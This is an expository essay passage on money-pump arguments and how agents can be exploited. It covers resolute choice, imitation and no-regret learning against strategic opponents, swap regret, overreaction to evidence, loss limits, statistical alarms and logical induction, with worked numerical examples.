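| It loses the ability to deviate | People who have made a plan can still break it |
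| It has a higher-order preference for steadfastness | That belongs among its ordinary preferences |
| It treats keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | Having made a plan is no reason to care about it later |
| It follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | With cyclic preferences it will prefer to deviate, so it still pays up front |

Several of these objections concern whether the preferences are rational, not whether the agent keeps its money. Gustafsson grants that an agent can defeat a money pump by changing its preferences, but he thinks this supports the argument against the original preferences.

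Gustafsson also objects that changing one's preferences or binding oneself is an extra option, which the original problem didn't include and which might have drawbacks. This matters in practice if the drinker has to do something to bind themselves, such as leaving their wallet with a friend. But Rabinowicz had already rejected a similar objection. He pointed out that a resolute agent makes a new decision at each step and could deviate at any of them, so it faces the original problem. That seems right for someone who keeps to plans out of habit, and it leaves Gustafsson's complaint about acting against one's preferences as the main objection.

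Whether that complaint succeeds depends on Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability. The online note *On Money-Pump Arguments* observes that Gustafsson's replies to both foresight and resoluteness rely on this principle. It rejects the principle because some decision problems reward agents who consider more than the branch they are on. In a standard example, a driver will rescue a hitchhiker stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay him in town. A hitchhiker who considers only what is still possible has no reason to pay once in town, so the driver leaves that hitchhiker behind.

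The drinker who faces an up-front payment is in a similar position, except that the prediction is their own. They pay because they foresee that they would take two lumps. If they could count on themselves to keep the original cup, they would have no reason to pay. This is a good argument for becoming a person who keeps to plans, but a weaker argument that each later refusal is rational, because by then the prediction has already affected whether they paid.

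In online debates during 2025 and 2026, defenders of resolute choice also cited a result that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choices depend only on what is still possible. An agent can therefore violate independence and still carry out its plans if it also takes into account what might have happened, as Machina's agent does with the die and the switch. Critics replied with Gustafsson's dilemma: such an agent either acts against its current preferences or has changed them.

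Gustafsson has also defended his position on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone had proposed a policy much like the extended no-worse rule. Gustafsson answered that the lost opportunity shouldn't concern an agent that can no longer take it. He added that his book's separate defence of separability, not the money pump itself, rules out the policy.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* also questions whether an outsider can tell that the agent is losing. Someone who pays to move from one city to another and back a thousand times may value the journeys. Gustafsson limits such replies by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that rationality requires indifference to having been pumped. Even if an outsider can't tell, the drinker knows whether they mind losing the cent.

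Rabinowicz takes a middle position, regarding resoluteness as a useful ability but not a requirement of rationality. He thinks people have it to different degrees, usually more over short periods than long ones, and can improve it with training. He compares an agent at different times to a family with shared property. Suppose a couple own a car that either can trade in without asking the other. The wife likes blue cars best, then red, then green, and the husband prefers green to blue. A dealer can trade her a blue car for their red one, then him a green car for the blue one, then her the red car for the green one, charging a fee each time. Neither has cyclic preferences, and both may see what is happening.

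He therefore recommends that an agent choose the best plan among those it expects to carry out. This suits a limited agent. For example, a drinker who knows they can't resist three lumps shouldn't rely on a plan that requires resisting them.

A rigid plan also has a drawback when something unexpected happens. A drinker who has resolved to refuse every offer would have to turn down an identical cup plus ten cents. But if they reconsider whenever an offer surprises them, an exploiter can keep making them reconsider by changing some detail each time. The narrower plan of never finishing a pump lets them take the ten cents without reconsidering their plan.

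### What looking ahead requires

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume that the agent knows every coming offer, but exploiters outside philosophy usually have no reason to announce them. (The up-front payment is an exception, since the drinker pays only because they have heard about the later offers.)

A mistaken forecast can undo the protection. Suppose the drinker believes that a refusal will end the offers. They take three lumps and refuse two. The exploiter offers two lumps again and calls it the final offer, so the drinker accepts. Then the exploiter returns and sells them the original cup for a cent. A drinker who believes each offer is the last has no more protection than one who never looks ahead.

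Even with perfect information, the number of possibilities grows quickly. If an exploiter makes n offers and each can go either way without ending the series, the tree contains

2ⁿ − 1

choices. That is 7 for three offers, 1,023 for ten, and more than a billion for thirty. Ordinary shopping is worse. Someone who can accept any one of ten offers each day, or none, has more than 19 million possible sequences in a week, even before considering chance events.

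An agent can reduce the work of looking ahead by treating different routes to the same position as one. In the pump with repeated offers, only the number of swaps so far matters, so thirty offers produce just 465 positions. This works only if the agent will choose the same way however it reached a position, which is what separability requires. An agent whose history influences its choices may have to consider some of those routes separately. The no-worse rule avoids this calculation by comparing each offer with a list.

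Backward induction also needs a last offer to start from. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers an endless series of offers that each add some money, where the agent can leave with its gains by refusing the next one. If it accepts every offer, it has to return everything and pay a penalty. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that the agent should take nothing, because any stopping point would be arbitrary and the agent wouldn't find it compelling when it got there. But an agent that followed an arbitrary rule of accepting ten offers and then leaving would keep ten payments.

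## Imitation and learning rules against an opponent who knows them

An agent that can't foresee future offers can still react to past results. It might copy whatever just worked for someone else, or gradually favour the choices that have worked best so far. Both rules take little effort, but an opponent who knows which one the agent uses can work out how it will respond to each move and plan many rounds ahead.

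Game theorists study this in repeated games, where two players choose actions simultaneously in each round and each player's payoff depends on both choices. The agents in these games have consistent preferences because they only want higher payoffs. An opponent who profits from an agent's rule is therefore engaging in meta-level arbitrage, not exploiting cyclic preferences.

### Copying the winner

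Under the rule "imitate the best", an agent repeats its last action unless the opponent earned more in the last round, in which case it copies the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent can lose every round to an opponent who knows this rule. If the agent opens with rock, the opponent plays paper and wins. The agent then copies paper and loses to scissors, then copies scissors and loses to rock. At $1 a round, it loses $100 in 100 rounds, and the rule has no condition for stopping.

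Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, asked in which symmetric games, where both players have the same actions and payoffs, an imitator is open to a money pump. In an earlier experiment, people playing a market game had easily beaten every learning program they faced except the one that imitated. The paper measures the opponent's success by her lead, which is her total payoff minus the imitator's. Imitation is subject to a money pump if this lead can grow without limit. It is "essentially unbeatable" if the total lead over any number of rounds never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round. The paper assumes that the opponent knows the imitator's rule and opening move, never makes a mistake and has unlimited patience, so any limit on her lead also applies to weaker opponents.

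In a game with finitely many actions, she can pump the imitator if and only if there is a set of actions in which every action loses to another action in the set. If such a set exists, she can always answer the imitator's current action with one that beats it. Conversely, she never needs to play an action that loses to the imitator's current one, because the imitator wouldn't copy it and she could have tied by matching the imitator instead. A lead that grows forever must therefore come from an endless run of winning actions, each of which the imitator copies. Because there are finitely many actions, the run eventually returns to an earlier one, and the actions on that loop form the set.

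This condition resembles cyclic preferences, with "beats" in place of "is preferred to". Adding an unbeatable action doesn't necessarily remove the danger. Suppose rock-paper-scissors also allows dynamite, which beats everything else. An imitator that opens with rock will never play dynamite, because it only copies what it sees and its opponent has no reason to play dynamite.

A game with only two actions cannot contain such a loop. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight.

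| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitator swerves | 3 each | Imitator 1, opponent 4 |
| Imitator goes straight | Imitator 4, opponent 1 | 0 each |

If the imitator starts by swerving, the opponent can go straight and take a lead of 3. The imitator then goes straight in every later round, so the opponent can't increase her lead.

Many economic games with more actions are also safe, including contributing to a public good, drawing on a shared resource, arms races and some forms of price competition. Competition between two sellers who choose how much to produce shows why. Suppose they produce x and y units at no cost, and the price is 12 − x − y. The first seller's lead in a round is then

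(12x − x²) − (12y − y²).

Each output has a score that doesn't depend on what the other seller does, and the lead is the difference between the two scores. Outputs of 3, 4, 5 and 6 score 27, 32, 35 and 36, and 36 is the highest possible score. Against an imitator that starts at 3, the opponent can go straight to 6 and gain a lead of 9, or go up one unit at a time and gain leads of 5, then 3, then 1. The total is 9 either way, and the opponent can gain nothing more once the imitator reaches 6.

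The imitator can still lose a lot when its opponent's lead is small. When both sellers produce 3 units, each earns 18 a round. When both produce 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything. The imitator is only 9 behind, but it has given up 18 in every round since, and it could be earning 9 a round by going back to 3 units. An opponent who wanted profit would have stayed at 3, but one who wanted to drive a rival out of business might have gone up to 6.

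The measure can also mislead in the other direction, by counting a game as a money pump when the agent is better off for playing. If the opponent gains $5 a round and the agent gains $1, the opponent's lead grows without limit, but the agent still makes money. For an agent that wants to protect its own money, the results on imitation are most useful in games like rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

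### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is an even simpler rule, in which the agent copies the opponent's last action whether or not that action won. It became famous through political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An opponent can get ahead once by defecting while the agent cooperates, but to do it again she must first cooperate while the agent defects, which cancels her lead.

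Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, found exactly which symmetric two-player games give this protection. In these games, called exact potential games, each action has a fixed score, as the sellers' outputs do, and a player's lead in any round is her action's score minus the other player's. Since the agent always plays the opponent's previous action, its score in each round equals hers in the round before. When her leads are added up, every score cancels except those of her latest action and the agent's first, so her total lead can't exceed the largest lead possible in a single round.

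Without such scores, tit-for-tat can fail where imitating only winners is safe. In one of the paper's examples, A beats B by 1, C beats A by 1, and C beats B by 10. No set of scores fits, because the first two margins imply that C should beat B by 2. The opponent can lead a tit-for-tat player around a cycle:

| Agent plays | Opponent plays | Change in opponent's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | −1 |
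| B | C | +10 |
| C | A | −1 |

The opponent gains 8 every three rounds by accepting two small losses to set up a large gain. This works against tit-for-tat because the agent copies losing moves too. An agent that copied only winning moves would stay with C once it got there, because nothing beats C. The opponent's strategy is the same as that of the exploiter who paid an agent $1 to complete a cycle that its margin rule would otherwise have blocked.

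*Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) defines a version of imitation for larger groups, in which an agent that has done worse than someone else copies the highest earner. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) considers an agent that copies one particular player in a larger game, and gives a condition on the payoffs under which that player can't beat the agent. The condition is the same whether the agent always copies or copies only after doing worse. But the guarantee covers only the copied player, so the agent may still lose to the others.

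### Learning from one's own payoffs

While an imitator looks at how well the opponent did, a learner tracks what each of its own actions has earned or would have earned. The usual measure of its success is regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A rule is called no-regret if its average regret per round falls towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does.

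The obvious rule is to play whichever action would have earned the most so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains how this fails when there are two actions and the opponent can predict the learner's choice. In every round, the opponent makes the chosen action pay nothing and the other pay $1. After 100 rounds the learner has earned nothing, but one of the two actions would have earned at least $50 if played every round. The same trick works against any rule that doesn't involve chance.

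A learner therefore has to randomise. One way to do this is a rule called exponential weights. The learner gives every action a weight, raises the weight of actions that pay well, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its weight. In a simple version with two actions, each weight starts at 1 and doubles every time its action pays $1. If one action has paid three times and the other once, their weights are 8 and 2, so the learner picks the first with 80% probability. An opponent who knows the rule and the weights still can't be sure which action the learner will pick next.

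With k actions, n rounds and payoffs between zero and h, a suitably tuned version of this rule has an average regret of at most

2h × √(ln k / n).

For three actions and payoffs of up to $1, that is about 21 cents a round over 100 rounds and about 2 cents a round over 10,000. The protection builds slowly. Someone who buys something once a week would take almost two centuries to reach 10,000 rounds.

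In rock-paper-scissors, a low-regret learner does far better than an imitator. However the opponent mixes moves, playing some single move every round would break even on average, so the learner must come close to breaking even. Low regret protects less in games where both players can gain or lose together, and especially little when the opponent sets the prices.

### Selling to a buyer who learns

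*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes at random. The buyer chooses bids with a no-regret rule, keeping a separate record for each value. The paper concentrates on mean-based rules, under which the buyer hardly ever chooses an option whose total payoff so far is well below the best. Exponential weights and most other common learning rules are mean-based.

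In the paper's example, the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter of them and $1 in the rest. Over 1,200 rounds, the items are worth $600 to the buyer in total, and a seller could earn at most $300 with a fixed price.

The seller can do better by giving the item away for the first 600 rounds and charging $1 from then on. The buyer can only accept those terms or bid nothing.

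| Value to the buyer | Gain while the item is free | What the buyer does at $1 | Later loss | Paid to the seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $150 | Buys to the end | $0 | $150 |
| 50 cents | $75 | Buys to the end | $75 | $150 |
| 25 cents | $75 | Buys until round 800 | $75 | $100 |

The buyer overpays because the free items have made buying look good. When the buyer values the item at 50 cents, buying has earned $75 by round 600, and its total stays above zero until the end. The seller collects $400. The buyer finishes with $150, but would have had $300 if it had taken the free items and then left.

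Yet the buyer has no regret. At a value of 50 cents, always buying and never buying would both have earned nothing overall. Regret compares the buyer's choices only with fixed alternatives, which don't include buying while it's free and then stopping.

A seller can take almost the whole $600 by offering more bids, each with its own run of good and bad terms. She can fix all the terms before the first round without knowing how likely each value is. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers, where the seller doesn't need to know exactly which learning rules they use.

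A simple way for a buyer to protect itself is never to bid more than the item is worth to it. The scheme above then fails, because the buyer must bid $1 to get the free items. The seller can still offer the item at 50 cents throughout and add a 25-cent option after the first 400 rounds. A buyer with a value of $1 gets used to paying 50 cents and never switches to the lower price. This brings in $350, the maximum under Braverman and colleagues' formula for a buyer that never overbids in this example. With a wider spread of values, the seller's advantage over a fixed price can become arbitrarily large, so the rule is only a partial defence.

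Under the better rule in the paper, the buyer also checks how it would have done by copying its own behaviour at lower values. With a value of 50 cents, it would notice that at 25 cents it gave up at round 800, and that doing the same would have left it with $50 instead of nothing. In the long run, a buyer that also learns from these comparisons has no reason to wish it had acted as though its value were lower. A sale must meet the same condition for buyers to reveal their values honestly, and under it no seller can earn more than the best fixed price would bring in.

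| How the buyer learns | Most the seller can earn in 1,200 rounds, roughly |
| --- | --- |
| Mean-based rule, any bid | $600 |
| Mean-based rule, never bidding above the item's value | $350 |
| Rule that also compares behaviour at lower values | $300 |

(These figures ignore the learning errors that disappear only over many rounds.)

Braverman and colleagues argue that stopping is the obvious response to paying $1 for something worth 50 cents only if you know how the example is built. For all the buyer knows, the high prices are temporary. That is a fair defence of learning slowly, but it doesn't explain why the buyer should let gains from free items offset later losses. A coffee drinker who refused to pay more for a cup than it was worth that day would have kept the full $300 without learning anything.

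### Swap regret

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the question from auctions to two-player games in general. It compares the opponent's earnings with the Stackelberg value, which is the most she could earn by announcing a strategy in advance, possibly a random one, and letting the learner choose its best reply. She can earn about this much against any no-regret learner by playing the same strategy in every round, because the learner eventually settles on its best reply. The danger for the learner is that she might earn more by changing her strategy partway through.

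In one of the paper's games, the opponent chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second. One small payoff is set here at 0.01.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants the learner to play Right while she plays Bottom. But if she announces that she will play Bottom with probability above one half, the learner's best reply is Middle, and she loses 2. If the probability is one half or lower, her expected payoff is at most zero. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

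Against a mean-based learner, the opponent can play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Left loses its lead within five rounds of the change, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply by far, but its total takes the rest of the game to climb back to 0. The opponent collects 2 a round for about 495 rounds, or 990 in total.

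The learner again has no regret, since it earns about zero and no fixed action would have earned more. But it would have gained about 495 by playing Middle instead each time it played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It is the most a learner could have gained by choosing one replacement for each action and making that swap every time it played the action.

A learner with low swap regret doesn't fall for the switch. As Hartline explains, it keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. When it moves to Right, it starts a new record in which Middle earns 1 a round and Right earns nothing, so Middle looks better at once. To keep these records, a learner with three actions must store nine totals instead of three, and one with 100 actions must store 10,000 instead of 100. The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour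 found a general way to convert any ordinary no-regret rule into one with low swap regret.

Deng and colleagues proved that, in every game of this kind, an opponent can't average much more than the Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. If the rounds are grouped by the learner's action, the action in each group must be close to the best reply to the opponent's mixture of moves in that group, or the learner would have substantial swap regret. The opponent could therefore have announced that mixture in advance and received the same reply, so her average payoff in each group, and therefore overall, can't be much above the Stackelberg value.

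The cap limits the opponent's profit but doesn't guarantee that the learner does well, because the opponent can still commit to a strategy that leaves the learner little. The cap also takes effect gradually. In Hartline's example, the learner loses only a tiny amount e by choosing the action that earns the opponent 1. If the learner tolerates an average regret of r, the opponent can earn r/e above the Stackelberg value, up to the full amount of 1. If e is a tenth of a cent and the opponent's prize is $1, an average regret of a twentieth of a cent gives her 50 cents a round. For a learner tuned for stakes of up to $1, the formula for exponential weights puts average regret below a tenth of a cent only after about 2.8 million rounds. The learner could learn much faster if it knew how small its own stakes were.

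Ordinary low regret is enough in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, such as rock-paper-scissors. It is also enough when the learner has only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret. The two-action result doesn't apply to the buyer who could only take the item or leave it and still lost money. Deng and colleagues assume that the learner's payoffs stay the same throughout, but the buyer's value for the item changed from round to round.

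Outside such special cases, a learner needs low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learning rule without it, an opponent can keep earning more than the Stackelberg value in some game. The proof builds that game to suit the rule and may give the opponent very many actions, so a learner that faces only a few ordinary games might be safe with a weaker guarantee.

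### Choosing among learning rules

Avoiding manipulation isn't always in the learner's interest. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites earlier work on contracts between an employer and a worker, where both can gain if the worker uses a rule that the employer can manipulate. An opponent who can steer a learner may steer it to an outcome that is better for both. Low swap regret can prevent this, in which case the learner misses the gain.

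The paper is about which rules a learner could sensibly adopt if it knows its own payoffs but not the opponent's. One rule dominates another if, in the long run, it earns the learner at least as much against every opponent and substantially more against some. In some games, exponential weights and several related rules are dominated, so a learner could switch to a better rule without doing worse in the long run against any opponent. Rules with low swap regret are never dominated. But infinitely many other rules are also undominated, and the rule that improves on exponential weights is often one that allows some swap regret.

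The paper compares learning rules by their menus. A rule's menu is the set of long-run patterns of play that an opponent could bring about against it. All rules with low swap regret have the same menu, so in the long run it makes no difference to an opponent which of them the learner uses. Every other no-regret rule's menu includes all of these patterns and possibly more. A learner that suspects it is facing a particular kind of opponent could start with this smallest menu and add patterns it would like that opponent to choose.

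In games with private information or several moves in sequence, it also isn't obvious what counts as replacing one action with another. Suppose a coffee drinker visits a café on half of all days and a bakery on half of all days. They might visit both on the same days, or never visit both on the same day. The instruction "whenever you visit both, stay at home instead" would change what they do on half of all days in the first case and on none in the second.

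In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues resolve this with a measure they call profile swap regret. They consider every way of dividing the average record of both players' choices into parts that each pair one strategy for the learner with one for the opponent. For each division, they calculate how much the learner would have gained by playing its best reply to the opponent's strategy in every part. Profile swap regret is the smallest of these gains. They prove that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in these broader games.

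They also give learning rules that achieve this with a manageable amount of computation. Over T rounds, the opponent's total gain above the Stackelberg value grows no faster than the square root of T, so a hundred times as many rounds allow at most about ten times the gain. The learner can keep its profile swap regret low even though calculating that regret from a record of play can be impractical.

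The result assumes that the learner can see what the opponent does. A learner that observes only what each of its own choices would have earned must meet a stricter condition. Shoppers are usually in that position, since they can see prices but not the strategy behind them.

### Reacting to news

The learners discussed so far revise their view of which action pays best. An agent may also revise its beliefs about the world and bet on them. The standard method for revising beliefs is Bayes' rule, which specifies exactly how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. Most people follow it only roughly. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) asked which departures from Bayes' rule someone else could exploit.

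In their model, an agent and an exploiter start with the same beliefs. The agent then receives evidence in private and updates by its own rule. The exploiter knows the rule but not the evidence, and offers a bet or a choice of bets, which the agent can decline. He succeeds if the agent loses money on average. He needs no private information about the world, and knows less about it than the agent does.

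An agent overreacts if its belief moves in the right direction but further than Bayes' rule allows, and underreacts if it doesn't move far enough. The exploiter can always profit from an agent that overreacts, but can never profit from one that underreacts to every piece of evidence.

Suppose, using invented figures, that rain and dry weather are equally likely. The agent sees either a wet or a dry forecast, also equally likely. The correct probability of rain is 70% after a wet forecast and 30% after a dry one, but an agent that overreacts believes 80% and 20%. The exploiter offers a bet that pays the agent $1 if it rains and costs it $3 if it doesn't. After a wet forecast, the agent accepts because it expects to gain 20 cents, but it actually loses 20 cents on average. After a dry forecast, it declines. Across both forecasts, the offer costs the agent an average of 10 cents.

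Now suppose the agent underreacts, putting the chance of rain at 60% after a wet forecast and 40% after a dry one. To mislead it after a wet forecast, the exploiter has to offer a bet on dry weather that looks slightly better than it is, such as one that pays $1 if it stays dry and costs 60 cents if it rains. The agent accepts and can expect to lose 12 cents. But it also accepts the same bet after a dry forecast, when it can expect to gain 52 cents, so the offer is worth 20 cents to the agent on average.

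The same thing happens with any single bet. An underreacting agent's belief lies between its starting belief and the correct one, so a bad bet can look good to the agent only if it also looked good under the starting belief. A bet's value under the starting belief is its average value over all the evidence that might arrive, so the exploiter can't gain from the agent on average. The paper extends this argument to choices among several bets.

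This protection works only if the exploiter makes his offers after the evidence arrives and doesn't see it himself. Suppose the evidence is a weather forecast. An exploiter who sees it and can bet both before and after it can make an underreacting agent lose for certain. Before the forecast, he sells the agent a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if it rains, with a refund if the forecast is dry. They also make an even bet of 5 cents, which the agent wins if the forecast is wet. If it is wet, the agent now thinks the ticket is worth 60 cents and sells it back for that amount, losing 10 cents on the ticket and winning 5 on the bet. If it is dry, the agent gets its refund and loses the bet, so it is 5 cents poorer in either case. This is a weak pump, and an agent that refused to trade twice with the same partner would avoid the resale.

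Several familiar habits fall on one side of the line or the other.

| How the agent updates | Can the exploiter profit? |
| --- | --- |
| Avoids beliefs close to certainty | No, if this only makes the agent underreact |
| Sometimes takes contrary evidence as confirmation | Yes, however rarely it happens |
| Starts from the wrong probabilities | Yes, when there are two possibilities and two possible pieces of evidence |
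| Makes random errors | No, if the belief always stays between the starting point and the correct one |

A formula that psychologists and economists often fit to people's judgements can go either way. If the two possibilities start out equally likely and the correct probability after the evidence is x, the agent believes

x^β / (x^β + (1 − x)^β).

The exploiter can profit when β is 2, which turns a correct probability of 70% into about 84%, but not when β is one half, which turns it into about 60%.

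This suggests a simple protective rule of moving only part of the way towards whatever the evidence seems to show. An agent that follows it will miss some gains. If it puts the chance of rain at 60% when the correct figure is 70%, it will refuse a bet that pays $1 if it rains and costs $1.80 if it doesn't, although the bet would earn 16 cents on average. The rule can also fail if the agent's first reaction is extreme enough. Someone who jumps from 50% to 95% and then goes back halfway still ends up above 70%.

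von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that this safety may explain why people mostly underreact in experiments that state the probabilities clearly. It is a possible explanation, but the model doesn't show that exploiters have ever driven people towards caution. The paper also notes that professional forecasters, households and investors tend to overreact to news, and they would seem to have more to lose.

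In the model, an overreacting agent can lose any amount, because the exploiter can multiply the stakes and the agent will still accept. An agent that refused any bet on which it could lose more than $10 would limit its loss per bet without changing how it forms beliefs. In the example with the 80% belief, the exploiter's best offer would then be a choice of two bets. One pays slightly more than $2.50 if it rains and costs $10 if it doesn't, and the other pays the same amount if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains. The agent would accept one of them after either forecast and lose about $1.25 on average, or roughly $450 a year if the exploiter made the offer every day.

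## Watching for losses from any source

Refusing any bet that could cost more than $10 limits what an agent loses on each bet, but not what it loses in total. The agent could track the total by watching its bank balance, which falls whether one exploiter or three hundred caused the losses, and whether they exploited its tastes, habits or beliefs.

An agent that watches its balance could stop trading once it has lost a fixed amount, or it could use statistics to judge whether its losses are more than bad luck.

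### A fixed loss limit

Suppose the coffee drinker decides to stop swapping cups after losing $5 in total. Three exploiters who sell one swap each would then get only $5 between them, as would 300 strangers or one stranger using any number of different names.

Once the drinker reaches the limit, they have to refuse every later swap, including the good ones. They could still safely accept an identical cup plus ten cents, but not a cup they merely prefer, because every swap in the pump offers a cup they prefer. If they start over each January, the exploiters can take $5 a year.

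The drinker also has to decide what counts as a loss. Every cup of coffee costs money, so they need to put a value on what they get for it. They can't derive that value from their preferences, because no set of prices fits cyclic preferences. They could use the café's prices, but the café charges the same for every cup, so the whole fee for any swap would count as a loss, even when the drinker has a good reason to want the new cup.

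Bad luck makes the limit harder to set. Suppose an agent's honest trades gain an average of g, and their results vary with a standard deviation of s, a measure of how far a typical result falls from the average. The chance that luck alone will ever take the agent's total down to a loss of L is roughly

exp(−2gL/s²).

If honest trades gain an average of 10 cents each, with a standard deviation of $10, an agent with a $100 loss limit has about an 82% chance of eventually hitting it without meeting an exploiter. To reduce that chance to 5%, the agent needs a limit of about $1,500. An exploiter who turns the average gain into an average loss of 10 cents would then need about 15,000 trades to push the agent to its limit. (This calculation and the later ones about limits and alarms are the author's own.) If honest trades only break even on average, bad luck will eventually take the agent past any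 limit.

The limit is also vulnerable to the same meta-level arbitrage as a limit of one trade a day. A café can use up the last few cents of a customer's limit with a minor swap before a cheaper rival makes an offer.

### A statistical alarm

An agent with an alarm keeps trading until its results are too bad to put down to chance. A common standard is the one-sided 5% level, at which an agent that breaks even on average has a 5% chance of a false alarm when it checks. After n trades, the alarm sounds if the agent has lost more than

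1.645 × s × √n.

A hidden loss of d per trade adds up to d × n on average. It grows in proportion to the number of trades, while the threshold grows only with the square root, so the loss eventually catches up. The alarm has an even chance of sounding when the two are equal, which happens after

n = (1.645 × s/d)²

trades. The agent that overreacts to weather forecasts and caps each loss at $10 loses $1.25 a bet on average, with a standard deviation of about $5.73. It has an even chance of noticing after 57 bets, when it has lost about $71.

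Smaller losses are much harder to find. The following figures assume a standard deviation of $10.

| Hidden loss per trade | Trades needed for an even chance of detection | Average loss by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | about 270 | about $270 |
| 10 cents | about 27,000 | about $2,700 |
| 1 cent | about 2.7 million | about $27,000 |

An exploiter who takes a tenth as much per trade can therefore take ten times as much in total before the agent has an even chance of noticing. But at ten trades a day, 27,000 trades take more than seven years and 2.7 million take about 740, so the exploiter needs patience. For a 95% chance of detecting the 10-cent loss, the agent needs about 108,000 trades, four times as many as for an even chance. By then it has lost about $10,800.

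These difficulties arise because results vary. The plain three-swap pump has the same result every time, so a list of past holdings reveals the loss after one cycle. An alarm is more useful for bets, second-hand goods and other trades where a single bad result isn't enough to show a problem.

When the alarm sounds, the agent could demand a margin, or refuse anything worse than what it has given up, and relax again later, rather than stop trading altogether. It would then face the drawbacks of a stricter rule only when it had some reason to. But the alarm doesn't identify which partner is responsible. If the agent keeps a separate record for each partner, ten exploiters who share the trades equally can each make 27,000 trades before their own record has an even chance of exposing them, and together they would take $27,000.

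### Staying below the alarm

An exploiter who knows when the agent checks can do better. Suppose the agent starts a new record every 1,000 trades. The alarm then sounds at a loss of about $520, but a hidden loss of 10 cents a trade comes to only $100. The hidden loss raises the chance of an alarm at each check from 5% to about 9%, and the agent would need many years of alarms to notice the difference.

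A single long record prevents this, but the exploiter can then take money more slowly as the record grows. If their total takings after n trades are $5 × √n, they have $500 after 10,000 trades and $5,000 after a million. The chance of an alarm at any one check stays at about 13%, however long the record gets. Checking more often doesn't solve the problem, because it also produces more false alarms. Even an agent that checks a fresh record once a year has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years.

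The exploiter can also add noise by offering side bets at fair odds. If these bets double the standard deviation of the agent's results, the agent needs four times as many trades to detect the loss.

Gains from honest trades can completely hide losses to an exploiter. If the agent's other dealings earn an average of 10 cents a trade and an exploiter takes those 10 cents, the agent breaks even, and an alarm triggered by losses doesn't go off. To detect the exploitation, the agent would have to compare its results with what it could have earned, as learners with regret guarantees do.

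### Prices that no simple strategy can beat

An alarm detects one pattern, a total that drifts downwards. A more ambitious monitor would detect every pattern that someone could profit from and correct it before the losses mounted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea furthest. It concerns beliefs about mathematics and logic, so it guards against something closer to a Dutch book than to a cycle of coffee cups.

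The agent gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it daily. The probability is also the price at which the agent must buy or sell a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent thinks a statement is 30% likely, for example, the share's price is 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of proof reveals which statements are theorems.

No limited agent can be completely safe in this position, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the agent hasn't worked out can sell it a losing bet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask for protection only against efficiently computable traders, which are limited too. A trader is a strategy that places orders each day based on all the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

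Such a trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. To apply this test, we value the trader's holdings under every outcome that the proofs so far leave open. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. After that, its gains grow by 50 cents a day without limit, so it exploits the agent.

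A trader can profit from the agent without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the proofs show that at least one of two statements holds, but not which one, and a share in each pays $1 if its statement is true. If the agent sells shares in one at 20 cents and in the other at 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5 and is certain to receive at least $10. It can repeat the purchase as long as the agent offers those prices.

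### How the agent sets its prices

The agent protects itself by simulating the traders and choosing its prices in response. The method has three parts.

One part, the market maker, handles a single trader and can inspect its orders for the day. It raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, until the trader has no profitable order left. Suppose the trader orders 0.6 − p shares of a statement when the price is p dollars, with a negative number meaning a sale. At 50 cents it would buy a tenth of a share, so the price has to rise to 60 cents, where the trader orders nothing. A trader that would buy at any price pushes the price up to $1, where a share can't make a profit.

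Suitable prices always exist if the trader's orders change smoothly with the prices, because of a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer about continuous functions. Without that condition, there could be no suitable price for a self-referring statement such as "my price is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the statement is true and a trader wants to buy, and at 50 cents it is false and the trader wants to sell. If the trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, it would trade at every price. A trader whose orders change smoothly must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

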